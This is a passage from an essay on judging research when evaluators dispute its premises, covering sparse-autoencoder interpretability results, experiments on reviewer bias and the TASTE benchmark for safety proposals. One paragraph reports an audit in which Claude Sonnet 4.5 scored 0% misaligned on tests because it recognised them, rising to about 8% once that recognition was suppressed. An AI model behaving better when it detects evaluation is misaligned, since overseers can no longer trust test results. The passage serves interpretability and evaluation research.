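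The two evaluators need evidence that bears on execution whatever they think of the premise. One source is a control, a test that good work should pass in any case. Suppose good researchers pass a particular control 90% of the time and poor ones 20% of the time, whether or not the premise is true. Another source is independent replication. Suppose two more teams, each with the same 0.70 chance of good execution, try the same idea and also fail. The credences then change as follows:

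| Evidence | Believer: execution | Believer: premise | Sceptic: execution | Sceptic: premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| The project fails | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| It fails, but the researcher passes the control | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| It fails, and so do two other teams | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

Passing the control leaves both evaluators with a higher opinion of the researcher than they had at the start, and the believer shifts some of the blame to the premise. The other teams' failures also help the researcher, because three teams are less likely to have all been careless than to have all relied on something false. The believer now thinks the premise is slightly more likely to be false than true.

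The linear probe was a good control in DeepMind's experiment. Its near-perfect score showed that the labels made sense, the team had collected the activations properly, and the activations contained the information needed to recognise harmful requests. A believer and a sceptic should therefore agree that Smith and colleagues ran a sound comparison, though they can still disagree about whether the team had built good SAEs.

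The team checked part of this too. It had trained its SAEs on ordinary text, which might have left out concepts that matter mainly in conversations with a chatbot. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap with the linear probes, so some of the shortfall came from how the team had trained its SAEs. Several variations on this extra training made little further difference.

The team also gave a linear probe the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. The probe's performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar requests and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Since this probe could draw on all the latents at once, the drop can't be due to the limit of 20 latents, so the SAEs were discarding information that the task needed.

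In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test. They built artificial data from known features so they could count how many an SAE found. Three of the four leading types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, while accounting for around 71% of the variation in the data. This data was made of distinct features by construction, so the failure can't be blamed on that premise being false. Real activations might suit SAEs better than this artificial data did, but a defender would have to explain why.

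The result is stronger evidence against the tool than against anyone who used it. An evaluator who considers only the premise and the researcher as possible causes would have to conclude that careful users of a poor tool were either careless or wrong about neural networks, when they may have been neither.

Replications also count against SAEs, though the teams were not all independent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on a wide range of datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, the probes beat ordinary methods only rarely, mostly when the labels were very unreliable or perhaps when there was little data. Two of the paper's five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on DeepMind's test, so their habits could have affected both studies. But Smith and colleagues also cite poor results from other groups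 that used SAEs to remove knowledge from models, steer their behaviour and detect deception. A group at Anthropic, however, found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology.

Kantamneni and colleagues are believable partly because they hoped for the opposite result. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they report that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and were discouraged that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong ordinary method to compare them with.

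The replications weaken even the one success DeepMind reported. While setting up its test, the team noticed a latent that seemed to respond to question marks, and realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. A probe could have scored well by detecting question marks, so the team removed this and similar clues. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs may be weak at acting on concepts people already have in mind but especially powerful for discovering ones nobody thought of, as in this case. This distinction explains much of the mixed record. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could find flaws in datasets about as well with simpler methods, so a fair test of this defence must also compare SAEs with a strong ordinary method.

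### The move to pragmatic interpretability

After its test, DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority but did not abandon it. Later in 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team gave up the aim of fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now starts from what would help advanced AI go well and chooses a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. It then tries the simplest method that might work.

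The team's example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers at Anthropic found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

The team also blamed itself for some of its slow progress on SAEs. It wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by measuring how accurately and sparsely its SAEs rebuilt activations instead of testing them on practical tasks. It had not known how to interpret these measurements or how accurate an SAE needed to be. Such measurements can be badly misleading. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs rebuilt most of the data but missed more than nine in ten of the true features.

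An evaluator could have pointed out this fault in research taste in 2024 without having any opinion about superposition, since believers and sceptics both have reason to want a measurement that would look different if SAEs did not work. The team's candour about the mistake is some evidence of good execution, because good execution includes making honest claims.

Proxy tasks don't remove Duhem's problem, though, because someone has to assume that a good method would do well on the chosen task. DeepMind's team made that assumption about detecting harmful intent and later doubted it. The team's rule is to ask beforehand whether success on the task would persuade people that they had made progress towards the larger goal. An evaluator could also ask whether failure would persuade them that they had not.

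One commenter, evidently Richard Ngo, objected that choosing research by its expected effect steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Another replied that most progress comes from incremental work. They disagree about how valuable theory is, and someone who shares Ngo's view could regard failure on a proxy task as almost irrelevant.

### The case against the whole programme

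In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) blame a much broader premise than any behind SAEs. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has long doubted that people can understand a large network by taking it apart. The essay appeared two months after DeepMind's results. A month before the essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for more interpretability work and predicted an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

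Part of their argument is theoretical. Neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking every molecule. A large model takes up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model would hardly need to be so big. So any explanation short enough to understand will leave out unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

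The rest of the AI Frontiers essay's argument is about the field's record of methods that seemed promising and then disappointed. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, but for at least one such method, the highlights barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. Researchers also spent months finding the components behind one narrow skill in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, but their explanation worked less well when the format of the question changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to scale down. They prefer representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks helped develop, which looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons.

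The record is the stronger half of their case because, as the worked example shows, when several groups fail with different methods, carelessness becomes a less likely explanation and anything the methods share becomes a more likely one. But the calculation has to include successes too. In the example, each failure cuts the odds on the premise by a factor of about 2.2, whereas one success multiplies them by 5.9. One success would therefore outweigh two failures, so a list of failures chosen by a critic can't settle whether the premise is true.

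Three months later, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the number of success stories was rising fast. The best reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott combines such successes with a more modest aim. Smith and colleagues had already argued that a decent approximation of a model's concepts might be enough to detect deception or track down a strange failure. Finding out whether a model thinks it is being tested, for example, does not require compressing a terabyte-sized model into a paragraph.

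The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports this reply, since looking inside the model corrected a safety test that had stopped working. But it gives little support to the original programme. Nanda (2025) noted in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering had worked better in that audit than more complex methods. Such steering adds or subtracts one direction across many neurons, which is close to what Hendrycks recommends. The worry about unusual cases also remains, because DeepMind's SAE probes did worst on unfamiliar requests, and a deceptive model would presumably be an unfamiliar case too.

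By then the two sides agreed on much. Wiblin, introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda, said Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". A commenter on the DeepMind team's post, evidently Hendrycks, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and said they had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research problems for this reason.

Hendrycks deserves some credit for saying so in advance, but not much. The sceptic in the worked example gave failure a probability of about 0.80 and the believer about 0.46, so one failure should move someone undecided between them from 50% to only about 64% in the sceptic's favour.

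### Were neurons readable all along?

In 2026 several researchers reexamined the premise that had led the field to SAEs. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can study neurons directly. Cammarata had helped to establish the opposite view. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and this became the standard example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because nothing later in the network recovers the car from those neurons. Cammarata knows of no second published example.

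According to Cammarata, a neuron that seems to detect an arbitrary mixture of things usually began by detecting one thing and expanded to related ones. For example, a language model neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The old image model was hard to read partly because of its design. Ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to at least 99%.

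Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model interpretable. Better tools and newer models account for some of the difference, but Cammarata says the 90% also depends on what the researcher counts as "one thing".

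Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide firmer numbers in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. All five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire, so this is not an independent check of Cammarata's claim.

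inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, supplied one for the result about weak activations, using 23 models from several developers. The model Goodfire tested sends each word to a few specialised subnetworks and also through one that is always on, and Goodfire had left the neurons in that one alone. Counting them, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. This leaves Goodfire's main finding standing but makes it less impressive, since 286,000 neurons are far too many for a person to read.

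A separate project in Anthropic's fellowship programme reached a similar conclusion to Cammarata's by a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 responds to seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the apostle. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

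This agreement is stronger evidence than another paper from Goodfire would be. Arora, Wu and colleagues had also reported in January 2026, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that ordinary neurons describe a model's workings as sparsely as SAEs do. Neurons are a useful baseline for SAEs because they need no extra training, so an SAE that can't beat them isn't worth training.

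The new work mostly concerns the neurons inside each layer, whereas DeepMind tested its SAEs on the residual stream, the running total that layers read from and add to. The new work therefore doesn't show that SAEs disappointed because networks never needed untangling. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the neurons to be free of superposition and the residual stream to have something like it. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and DeepMind's team could still have been right that the activations it studied needed untangling.

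In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons, too, usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though they generally did better than a keyword search. Their neurons used no labels and DeepMind's SAE probes did, so the tests are not directly comparable. Still, if labelled examples help this much on this kind of task, losing to a linear probe is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seemed in 2025.

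A sceptic could also ask for harder tests of the new claims. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that the purpose of interpretability is to predict behaviour in new situations, and suggests trying Goodfire's descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns a model has to learn on the spot. inneratom-ai plans to check the 90% figure by having neurons labelled independently.

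If that figure holds up, much of the blame for the years spent on SAEs will fall on how researchers interpreted a few early examples. The car circuit was Cammarata and Olah's own result, so misreading it was a mistake of execution. The people who later trained SAEs took superposition as a premise from respected colleagues, and they could have done excellent work based on it. An evaluator can fairly ask whether they had an easy way to check that premise, such as comparing their SAEs with the neurons they started from.

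## Experiments on reviewers who disagree with a conclusion

In a worked example, an evaluator can lower the score for a premise without changing the score for the researcher, but real reviewers form both opinions while reading the same pages. Since the 1970s, psychologists and others have tested whether trained people can judge a study's method when they dislike its result, mostly by showing different reviewers the same study with different results.

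### Mahoney's five manuscripts

*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) reported what was apparently the first controlled experiment on how journals review papers. Mahoney recruited 75 guest reviewers from a journal that championed behaviourist psychology, whose followers favoured rewarding children for schoolwork. Other psychologists had argued that a child who gets prizes for doing puzzles may lose interest in puzzles once the prizes stop, but behaviourists mostly denied that rewards backfire in this way.

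Mahoney wrote a short paper about an invented experiment on whether prizes reduce children's interest, and gave each reviewer one of five versions at random. The introduction and method were the same in all five. In one version, the children who had received prizes kept their interest. In another, he swapped the labels on two curves in the graph, so that prizes seemed to have reduced it. A third version had no results, and the last two had ambiguous results with a discussion that favoured one side or the other.

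Mahoney received 67 reviews. The marks below run from 0 to 6, and the last column concerns an accidental mistake in his method section, where he wrote that the experimenters divided eight children into groups of three.

| Version | Reviewers | Method | Recommendation | Noticed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour rewards | 12 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results count against rewards | 14 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
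| No results | 14 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed results, discussion favours rewards | 13 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed results, discussion counts against rewards | 14 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

One reviewer of the first version called it "a very fine study", while a reviewer of the second found so many problems that it was "difficult to decide where to begin". But ten of the 14 hostile reviewers found a real mistake that nine of the 12 friendly reviewers missed.

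The experiment is weaker than these contrasts suggest. Mahoney inferred the reviewers' beliefs from the journal they worked for, and he had no comparison group of reviewers with the opposing view. The difference in method marks between the first two versions was barely statistically significant, and a test across all five versions found no significant difference. The last two rows also don't fit a simple bias explanation well, because reviewers whose paper ended by criticising rewards noticed the mistake about half as often as those whose paper defended them, though with groups this small that difference could easily be chance.

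Mahoney also reported that reviewers hardly agreed about the method, with a coefficient of 0.03 where they had predicted 0.69. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because the figure matches a calculation that treats the five versions as five different papers. Since all five had the same method, that calculation would give a result close to zero even if the reviewers had differed only slightly.

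The spread of the marks is better evidence. Reviewers could give the method 0, 2, 4 or 6, and among those who saw no results the standard deviation was 2.2, about what picking marks at random would produce. Hiding the results therefore removes one source of error, but reviewers may still disagree widely about whether the method is any good.

### Emerson's planted errors

Emerson and colleagues (2010) ran a larger and simpler experiment on reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. They wrote two versions of a fabricated medical trial, one with a positive main finding and one that found no difference. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, they planted five subtle errors in each version. They randomly assigned each of 238 reviewers one version, and 210 sent back reviews.

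| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average number of planted errors found | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |

The two methods sections were identical, as EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* notes. With 210 reviews, chance is a much less likely explanation than it was in Mahoney's experiment, but the gap in methods scores is also smaller, at about 9%. Most reviewers were willing to publish either version.

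The error counts are more worrying. Reviewers of the no-difference version found twice as many errors as the other reviewers but still missed more than four in five of the errors. A journal that relied on disappointed reviewers to catch mistakes would miss most of them, and would miss even more in papers that reviewers liked.

The experiment is also only indirect evidence about belief. It compares a positive finding with no finding, so it applies to reviewers who disagree with a conclusion only if most of them expected the treatment to work. Reviewers might also prefer positive findings because they seem more useful, even with no opinion about this one. The size of the effect is uncertain too. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes a later experiment that was preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan before collecting data. It found that reviewers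 do prefer positive results, but not by a huge amount. According to Discover, the few earlier studies with similar designs, including one from 2010, generally found larger effects.

### Parapsychologists and sceptics

Jonathan Koehler's 1993 experiments included people on both sides, which Mahoney's design did not. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes two of Koehler's experiments. In the first, Koehler gave participants either weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them studies of low or high quality. Participants rated studies that agreed with their new beliefs more favourably, especially when those beliefs were strong. Because Koehler had supplied the beliefs, the participants could not have been defending a career or a reputation.

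*Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013) describes Koehler's second experiment, for which he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. Each person assessed a report of an invented but realistic ganzfeld experiment, in which a receiver relaxes under mild sensory deprivation and tries to identify a picture that a sender elsewhere is concentrating on. The report was either good or bad, depending on such things as how the experimenters randomised the pictures and whether the judges were blind, and its results were either positive or negative.

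Both camps gave better ratings to studies that supported their own view. The effect was larger among the sceptics, but the difference between the camps was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p < 0.10). Only 38% of the parapsychologists (about 74 people) and 30% of the sceptics (about 39) replied. There were four versions of the report, so roughly ten sceptics rated each one, and the people who replied may have been those with the strongest feelings.

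Koehler also collected written comments, which were mostly negative for good and bad studies alike. The sceptics criticised the good study less than the bad one, while the parapsychologists criticised both equally. So the sceptics' comments depended more on the quality of the work, even though their ratings depended more on the result. Ersby suggests that sceptics who gave a good study a low mark may have been unable to justify the mark in detail. If so, an editor would learn more from a reviewer's stated reasons than from the score.

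People who are almost certain that telepathy doesn't exist have a good reason to suspect an experiment that finds it, so the sceptics weren't necessarily the more prejudiced camp.

### When an unwelcome result is evidence of a bad study

Suppose a reviewer thinks a study has an 80% chance of being sound. Sound studies get the right answer 90% of the time, and unsound ones 50% of the time. The study reports a result against a hypothesis the reviewer was 90% confident in.

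A sound study could have reported this result because the hypothesis is true and the study was wrong by chance (0.9 × 0.1), or because the hypothesis is false and the study was right (0.1 × 0.9). These probabilities add up to 0.18, so the chance that the study is sound and reports this result is 0.8 × 0.18, or 0.144. The chance that it is unsound and reports this result is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. The reviewer should therefore be 0.144 ÷ 0.244, or about 59%, confident that the study is sound.

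A reviewer who gave the hypothesis a credence of only 0.1 should do the same sum and become *more* confident, at about 87%. The two agreed about the study before they saw the result, and neither has made a mistake. The table gives the same calculation for other starting points:

| Reviewer's credence in the hypothesis | Confidence that the study is sound, if the result supports it | Confidence that the study is sound, if the result counts against it |
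|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 87% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 87% |
| 0.001 | 45% | 88% |

The last row could represent a firm sceptic about telepathy. The result moves this person's opinion of the study by 43 percentage points, compared with 28 for a parapsychologist who gives telepathy a probability of 0.9. Perfectly rational reviewers would therefore produce the pattern Koehler found if the sceptics were surer of their view than the parapsychologists were of theirs. Koehler's sceptics may not have been rational, but the larger effect among them is poor evidence that they were less rational than the parapsychologists.

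However, the calculation doesn't justify a lower mark for a method the reviewer can inspect. The result is a clue to things the reviewer can't see, such as whether the experimenters followed their own procedure or dropped inconvenient data. If the paper says a computer randomised the pictures, that was a good choice of procedure whatever the experiment found.

An unwelcome result also matters less as a clue as the reviewer checks more of the method. If a careful reading has raised the reviewer's confidence that the study is sound from 80% to 99%, the same unwelcome result should lower it only to 97%. Reviewers marking a method must partly guess what the authors left out, so some difference between Mahoney's groups could have been reasonable. But reviewers who read the same description of the same procedure should mostly have given it the same mark.

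Reviewers also have a practical reason to keep the two judgements apart. Suppose an editor, like the reviewer, is 90% confident in the hypothesis and relies on the reviewer's opinion of the method. If the reviewer reports that the study is 80% likely to be sound, the unwelcome result should lower the editor's credence in the hypothesis to about 66%. If the reviewer has already marked the study down to 59% because of the result, and the editor takes this as an opinion of the method alone, the editor's credence falls only to about 76%. That drop is too small because the editor has counted the same surprise twice.

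MacCoun similarly argues that a reviewer's prior belief can properly affect their final opinion of a hypothesis, as long as they have assessed the strength of the new evidence soundly. Reviewers may also apply different standards of proof. An editor who thinks publishing a false finding is four times as bad as rejecting a true one should want to be 80% sure before publishing, while an editor who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad needs only 50%. The two editors can reasonably reach different decisions about the same paper, but their different standards give them no reason to disagree about the strength of its evidence.

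*Of preferences and priors* reports four studies with a total of 4,010 participants, some of whom judged the quality of politically relevant research before they knew its results. Their ratings served as a benchmark for the ratings of people who did know. What participants wanted to be true and what they already believed each independently biased their ratings. The calculation above could justify part of the effect of prior beliefs but none of the effect of preferences.

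Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, search harder for ways to refute them, and then judge them weaker. It makes some sense to look for faults where they are more likely, and in the example the believer should think an unwelcome study about three times as likely to be unsound as a welcome one (41% against 13%). But that doesn't excuse checking only the unwelcome studies, and a reviewer who does so can't cite the number of faults they found as evidence that the other camp does worse work.

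### Accepting premises for the sake of argument

All of these reviewers had to judge evidence, which leaves much more room than a logic puzzle to argue about what a rational person would do. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people to assume that a set of premises was true and judge whether a conclusion followed. This is conditional evaluation in its simplest form. People don't need to decide whether the premises are plausible, and their answer is either right or wrong.

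One pair of premises was that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the inexpensive ones can't be. Few people believe this conclusion, but the argument is valid. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes. That claim is obviously true, but the premises allow for a world in which expensive cigarettes are the only addictive things.

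Here are the percentages of people who said that the conclusion followed:

| | First experiment (24 people) | Second experiment (64 people) | Third experiment (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one believes its conclusion, regardless of its logic. Evans and colleagues found that people in their third experiment were right 97% of the time when logic and belief agreed, but only 43% of the time when they conflicted, a little worse than guessing. This happened even though the instructions stressed that people should answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage. The bias also persisted in the second experiment when the premises stood alone instead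 of in a short news article, and when people did not have to explain their answers.

People paid more attention to logic when they disbelieved the conclusion. In the third experiment, they accepted valid arguments 47 percentage points more often than invalid ones when they disbelieved the conclusion, but only 24 points more often when they believed it. Mahoney's hostile reviewers were similarly better at spotting his mistake. Someone who wants to know whether an argument has a flaw should therefore ask a person who rejects the conclusion. But they should check any reported flaw themselves, because that person may also reject about half of the valid arguments.

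In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues give two main explanations for this pattern. One is that people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. The other is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow *necessarily*, so they accept a conclusion they believe when it is merely compatible with the premises. The second explanation suggests a simple remedy, which is to ask reviewers to describe a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion false.

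In the first two experiments, people who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion tended to mention the premises when they explained their answer, while those who rejected it tended to bring in irrelevant information. This difference may not reflect a stable ability to put beliefs aside. Everyone in the third experiment faced two problems of this kind, and in this small group, accepting the first conclusion hardly predicted accepting the second. Nine of the 16 people who accepted the first conclusion also accepted the second, compared with eight of the 16 who rejected the first.

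All the participants were students, and those in the first two experiments had no experience of such puzzles. Professional reviewers would presumably do better at the logic. But the "unbelievable" conclusions were only mildly so, since people who rated them put them on average about one point below the middle of a seven-point scale. An evaluator who thinks it absurd that AI could take over the world has a much stronger belief to put aside. MIRI's reviewers were instructed in 2016 to set aside the agenda's merit, which is the same mental task, but with longer arguments and no answer key.

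Ordinary arguments seem no easier to judge. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments in which people's prior beliefs affected their judgements of political arguments more than the quality of the arguments did.

### What makes the effect smaller

An experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) led to the most useful remedy. They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it, and gave each two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One compared different states, and the other compared the same states before and after they adopted the penalty. For half the students, the first study found deterrence and the second did not. For the other half, the results were reversed. Students preferred whichever study supported their view, and criticised either design when its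 results contradicted that view.

MacCoun reports that in a 1985 follow-up, Lord and colleagues eliminated the effect by telling people to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite. Telling people to try to be unbiased did not work. Asking reviewers to be fair gives them nothing specific to do, and most of them probably think they are being fair already. Asking them to imagine the opposite result makes them notice that they would have accepted the same sample size in a study they liked.

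Mahoney proposed that reviewers judge a paper's relevance and method before seeing its results. His own reviewers disliked this, and several complained about having to assess half a paper. But the blinded ratings in *Of preferences and priors* depend on the same idea, and a journal or funder can easily hide results from reviewers whenever there are any.

The choice of reviewer matters too. According to MacCoun, researchers have found it easy to reproduce the bias in people with extreme views but difficult in people with moderate ones. Experience may also reduce the bias. *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data* describes a survey in which 623 biologists saw ambiguous scatterplots with only the labels changed. Many saw a stronger relationship when the labels led them to expect one, but this was more common among inexperienced researchers and weaker among the most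 experienced. This is only modest support for trusting senior reviewers, because reading a graph is a narrower task than reviewing a paper.

### Panels that use the applicant's own standards

People who award research grants face deeper disagreements than these, and some seem to manage. Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow (2009), in *Fairness as Appropriateness*, studied 12 panels that awarded prestigious fellowships in the social sciences and humanities. They conducted 81 interviews, 66 with 49 panel members and the rest with the officials and chairs who ran the panels.

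The panellists disagreed about what research is for. Some wanted applicants to test general hypotheses, while others wanted them to study a particular case closely. They also disagreed about whether a researcher's politics or identity had a legitimate place in the work. More than half of the social scientists, but none of the humanists, judged proposals in the style that Mallard and colleagues call positivist, looking for hypotheses that evidence could prove wrong. Yet almost all believed that their panel had been fair and had found the best proposals.

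Mallard and colleagues found that panellists tried to judge each proposal by the standards of the applicant's own discipline rather than agree on one set of criteria. They call this "cognitive contextualization". For example, an anthropologist rated a political scientist's proposal highly because it included an enormous amount of fieldwork *for a political scientist*, but would have given the same proposal a lower rating if it had come from an anthropologist. Panellists also kept quiet when they felt unqualified. One political scientist who had trouble seeing the merit of very specific historical studies said, "I tend to shut up on the history ones."

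This is more encouraging than the experiments because the panel members were making real decisions over many hours, with colleagues who could object if they imposed their own preferences. The officials who ran the panels also chose members who could recognise good work of several kinds. An evaluator who has to defend a low mark to a specialist in the applicant's field has a reason to be careful that Mahoney's reviewers lacked because they worked alone.

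But Mallard and colleagues relied mostly on panellists' own accounts of their fairness. They observed only three of the panels and did not test whether the panels picked the best proposals. Koehler's sceptics would probably have called themselves fair too. It is also unclear whether fieldwork should count as sufficient just because it is unusual for the discipline, since whether it supports the applicant's claims depends on what those claims are.

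The arrangement broke down three times. In one case, a geographer had proposed to "measure" a change. An economist expected numbers and complained that the proposal had no method for producing them, while a historian thought she meant a qualitative assessment. When colleagues accused the economist of imposing his own discipline's standards, he replied, "I'm holding her to her own standards." The panel had seven minutes to discuss the proposal and funded it after the historian, in his own words, had "thrown a fit". Both men were trying to judge the proposal by the applicant's standards, but they disagreed about what those standards were.

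In another case, a political theorist defended a philosophy proposal against scholars from other fields. They normally deferred to specialists, but refused this time because they thought the applicant had strayed into their own subjects. The third proposal offended a political scientist, who called it ideological, while some of his colleagues considered political commitment a strength. The chair asked two panellists who had not read it for their opinions. When both disliked it, its main supporter gave way.

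An alignment funder could copy much of this, including the fresh readers. But a discipline is a better source of standards than an agenda. Thousands of anthropologists compete with one another, and their standards for fieldwork are much older than any one application. An alignment agenda's standards may be the applicant's own, as Wentworth's partly were, so it would be safer to use those of the nearest established field, such as mathematics for a proof or machine learning for an experiment.

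### Premises about the future

Alignment researchers publish some experiments whose results please one camp and annoy another, and the findings about reviewers should apply fairly directly to those. But many of their disputes are about a premise rather than a result, such as whether AI capabilities will grow smoothly, and the findings may apply less directly to these.

First, a premise is harder to hide than results. An editor can remove the results from a paper and still send reviewers the method. If a funder removes the premise from an agent foundations proposal, a reviewer can check whether the proof is correct but can't tell why anyone would want it or whether it is progress. Reviewers in a small field may also guess the premise from the vocabulary.

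Second, evaluators have less justification for letting a premise affect their opinion of the work. An unwelcome result can be evidence of a bad study because bad studies produce wrong results more often than good ones. But a researcher usually holds a premise about future AI before starting the work, so the work didn't produce it. If careful and careless researchers are equally likely to hold the premise, holding it is no evidence of whether this researcher is careful. If an evaluator thinks careful researchers are half as likely to hold it as careless ones, an initial 80% confidence that the researcher is careful should fall to 67%. But the evaluator would need to base that estimate on something other than their own dislike of the premise, such as the track records of people who hold it.

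Third, disbelieving a premise is different from disbelieving a conclusion. The students in Evans's experiments had to accept two short statements and check one step. Someone who reviews an informal argument about superintelligence has to keep a premise they reject in mind over many pages, and at each step decide what would be likely *if* it were true. They may slip back into their own view without noticing. Nobody in these studies had to do this for long, so we can't use the results to estimate how large the bias would be. I would guess it is larger than in a syllogism, but a reviewer who is used to arguing with the other camp might do better than a student who is seeing the puzzle for the first time.

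Finally, the experimenters knew the right answers, because Emerson and colleagues had planted the errors and Evans and colleagues could prove which arguments were valid. Nobody can yet check a forecast about superintelligence this way. But an experimenter could still keep a proof or an experiment fixed, change only the introduction, and see whether reviewers from different camps marked the technical work differently. That would measure the bias without settling which view of the future is correct.

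## Asking safety researchers to score direction and approach separately

Between March and June 2026, a team from Anthropic and its fellowship programme collected some of the scores that such an experiment would need. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the team asked experienced safety researchers to score a research proposal's direction separately from its approach. The team wanted a benchmark for testing whether AI models can judge safety research, so it first had to measure how much the researchers agreed with one another.

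### How TASTE works

The team built the benchmark in five steps:

1. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, which runs four-month projects, and worked out what question might have prompted each one. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45.
2. The same model wrote 80 short proposals for each question. Several rounds of mostly automated selection, one of which favoured proposals that resembled the human ones, cut these to three per question, or 135 in all.
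3. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals, four researchers to each question. They gave every proposal three marks from 1 to 5: one overall, one for its high-level direction (the problem, research questions and deliverable), and one for its approach (the plan of work). They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong.
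4. The four researchers split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal.
5. The team kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had put one proposal at least two points above the other overall. It let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92. That researcher's preference became the correct answer.

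Because nobody carried out the proposals, the approach score covers experimental design, which Nanda counts as part of taste, but not how well anyone would run the experiments.

### What the agreement figures measure

The team checked each preference against the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Before discussion they agreed 53% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. Strong-confidence preferences after discussion did better, at 68%. These are the figures for proposals that answered the same question:

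| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

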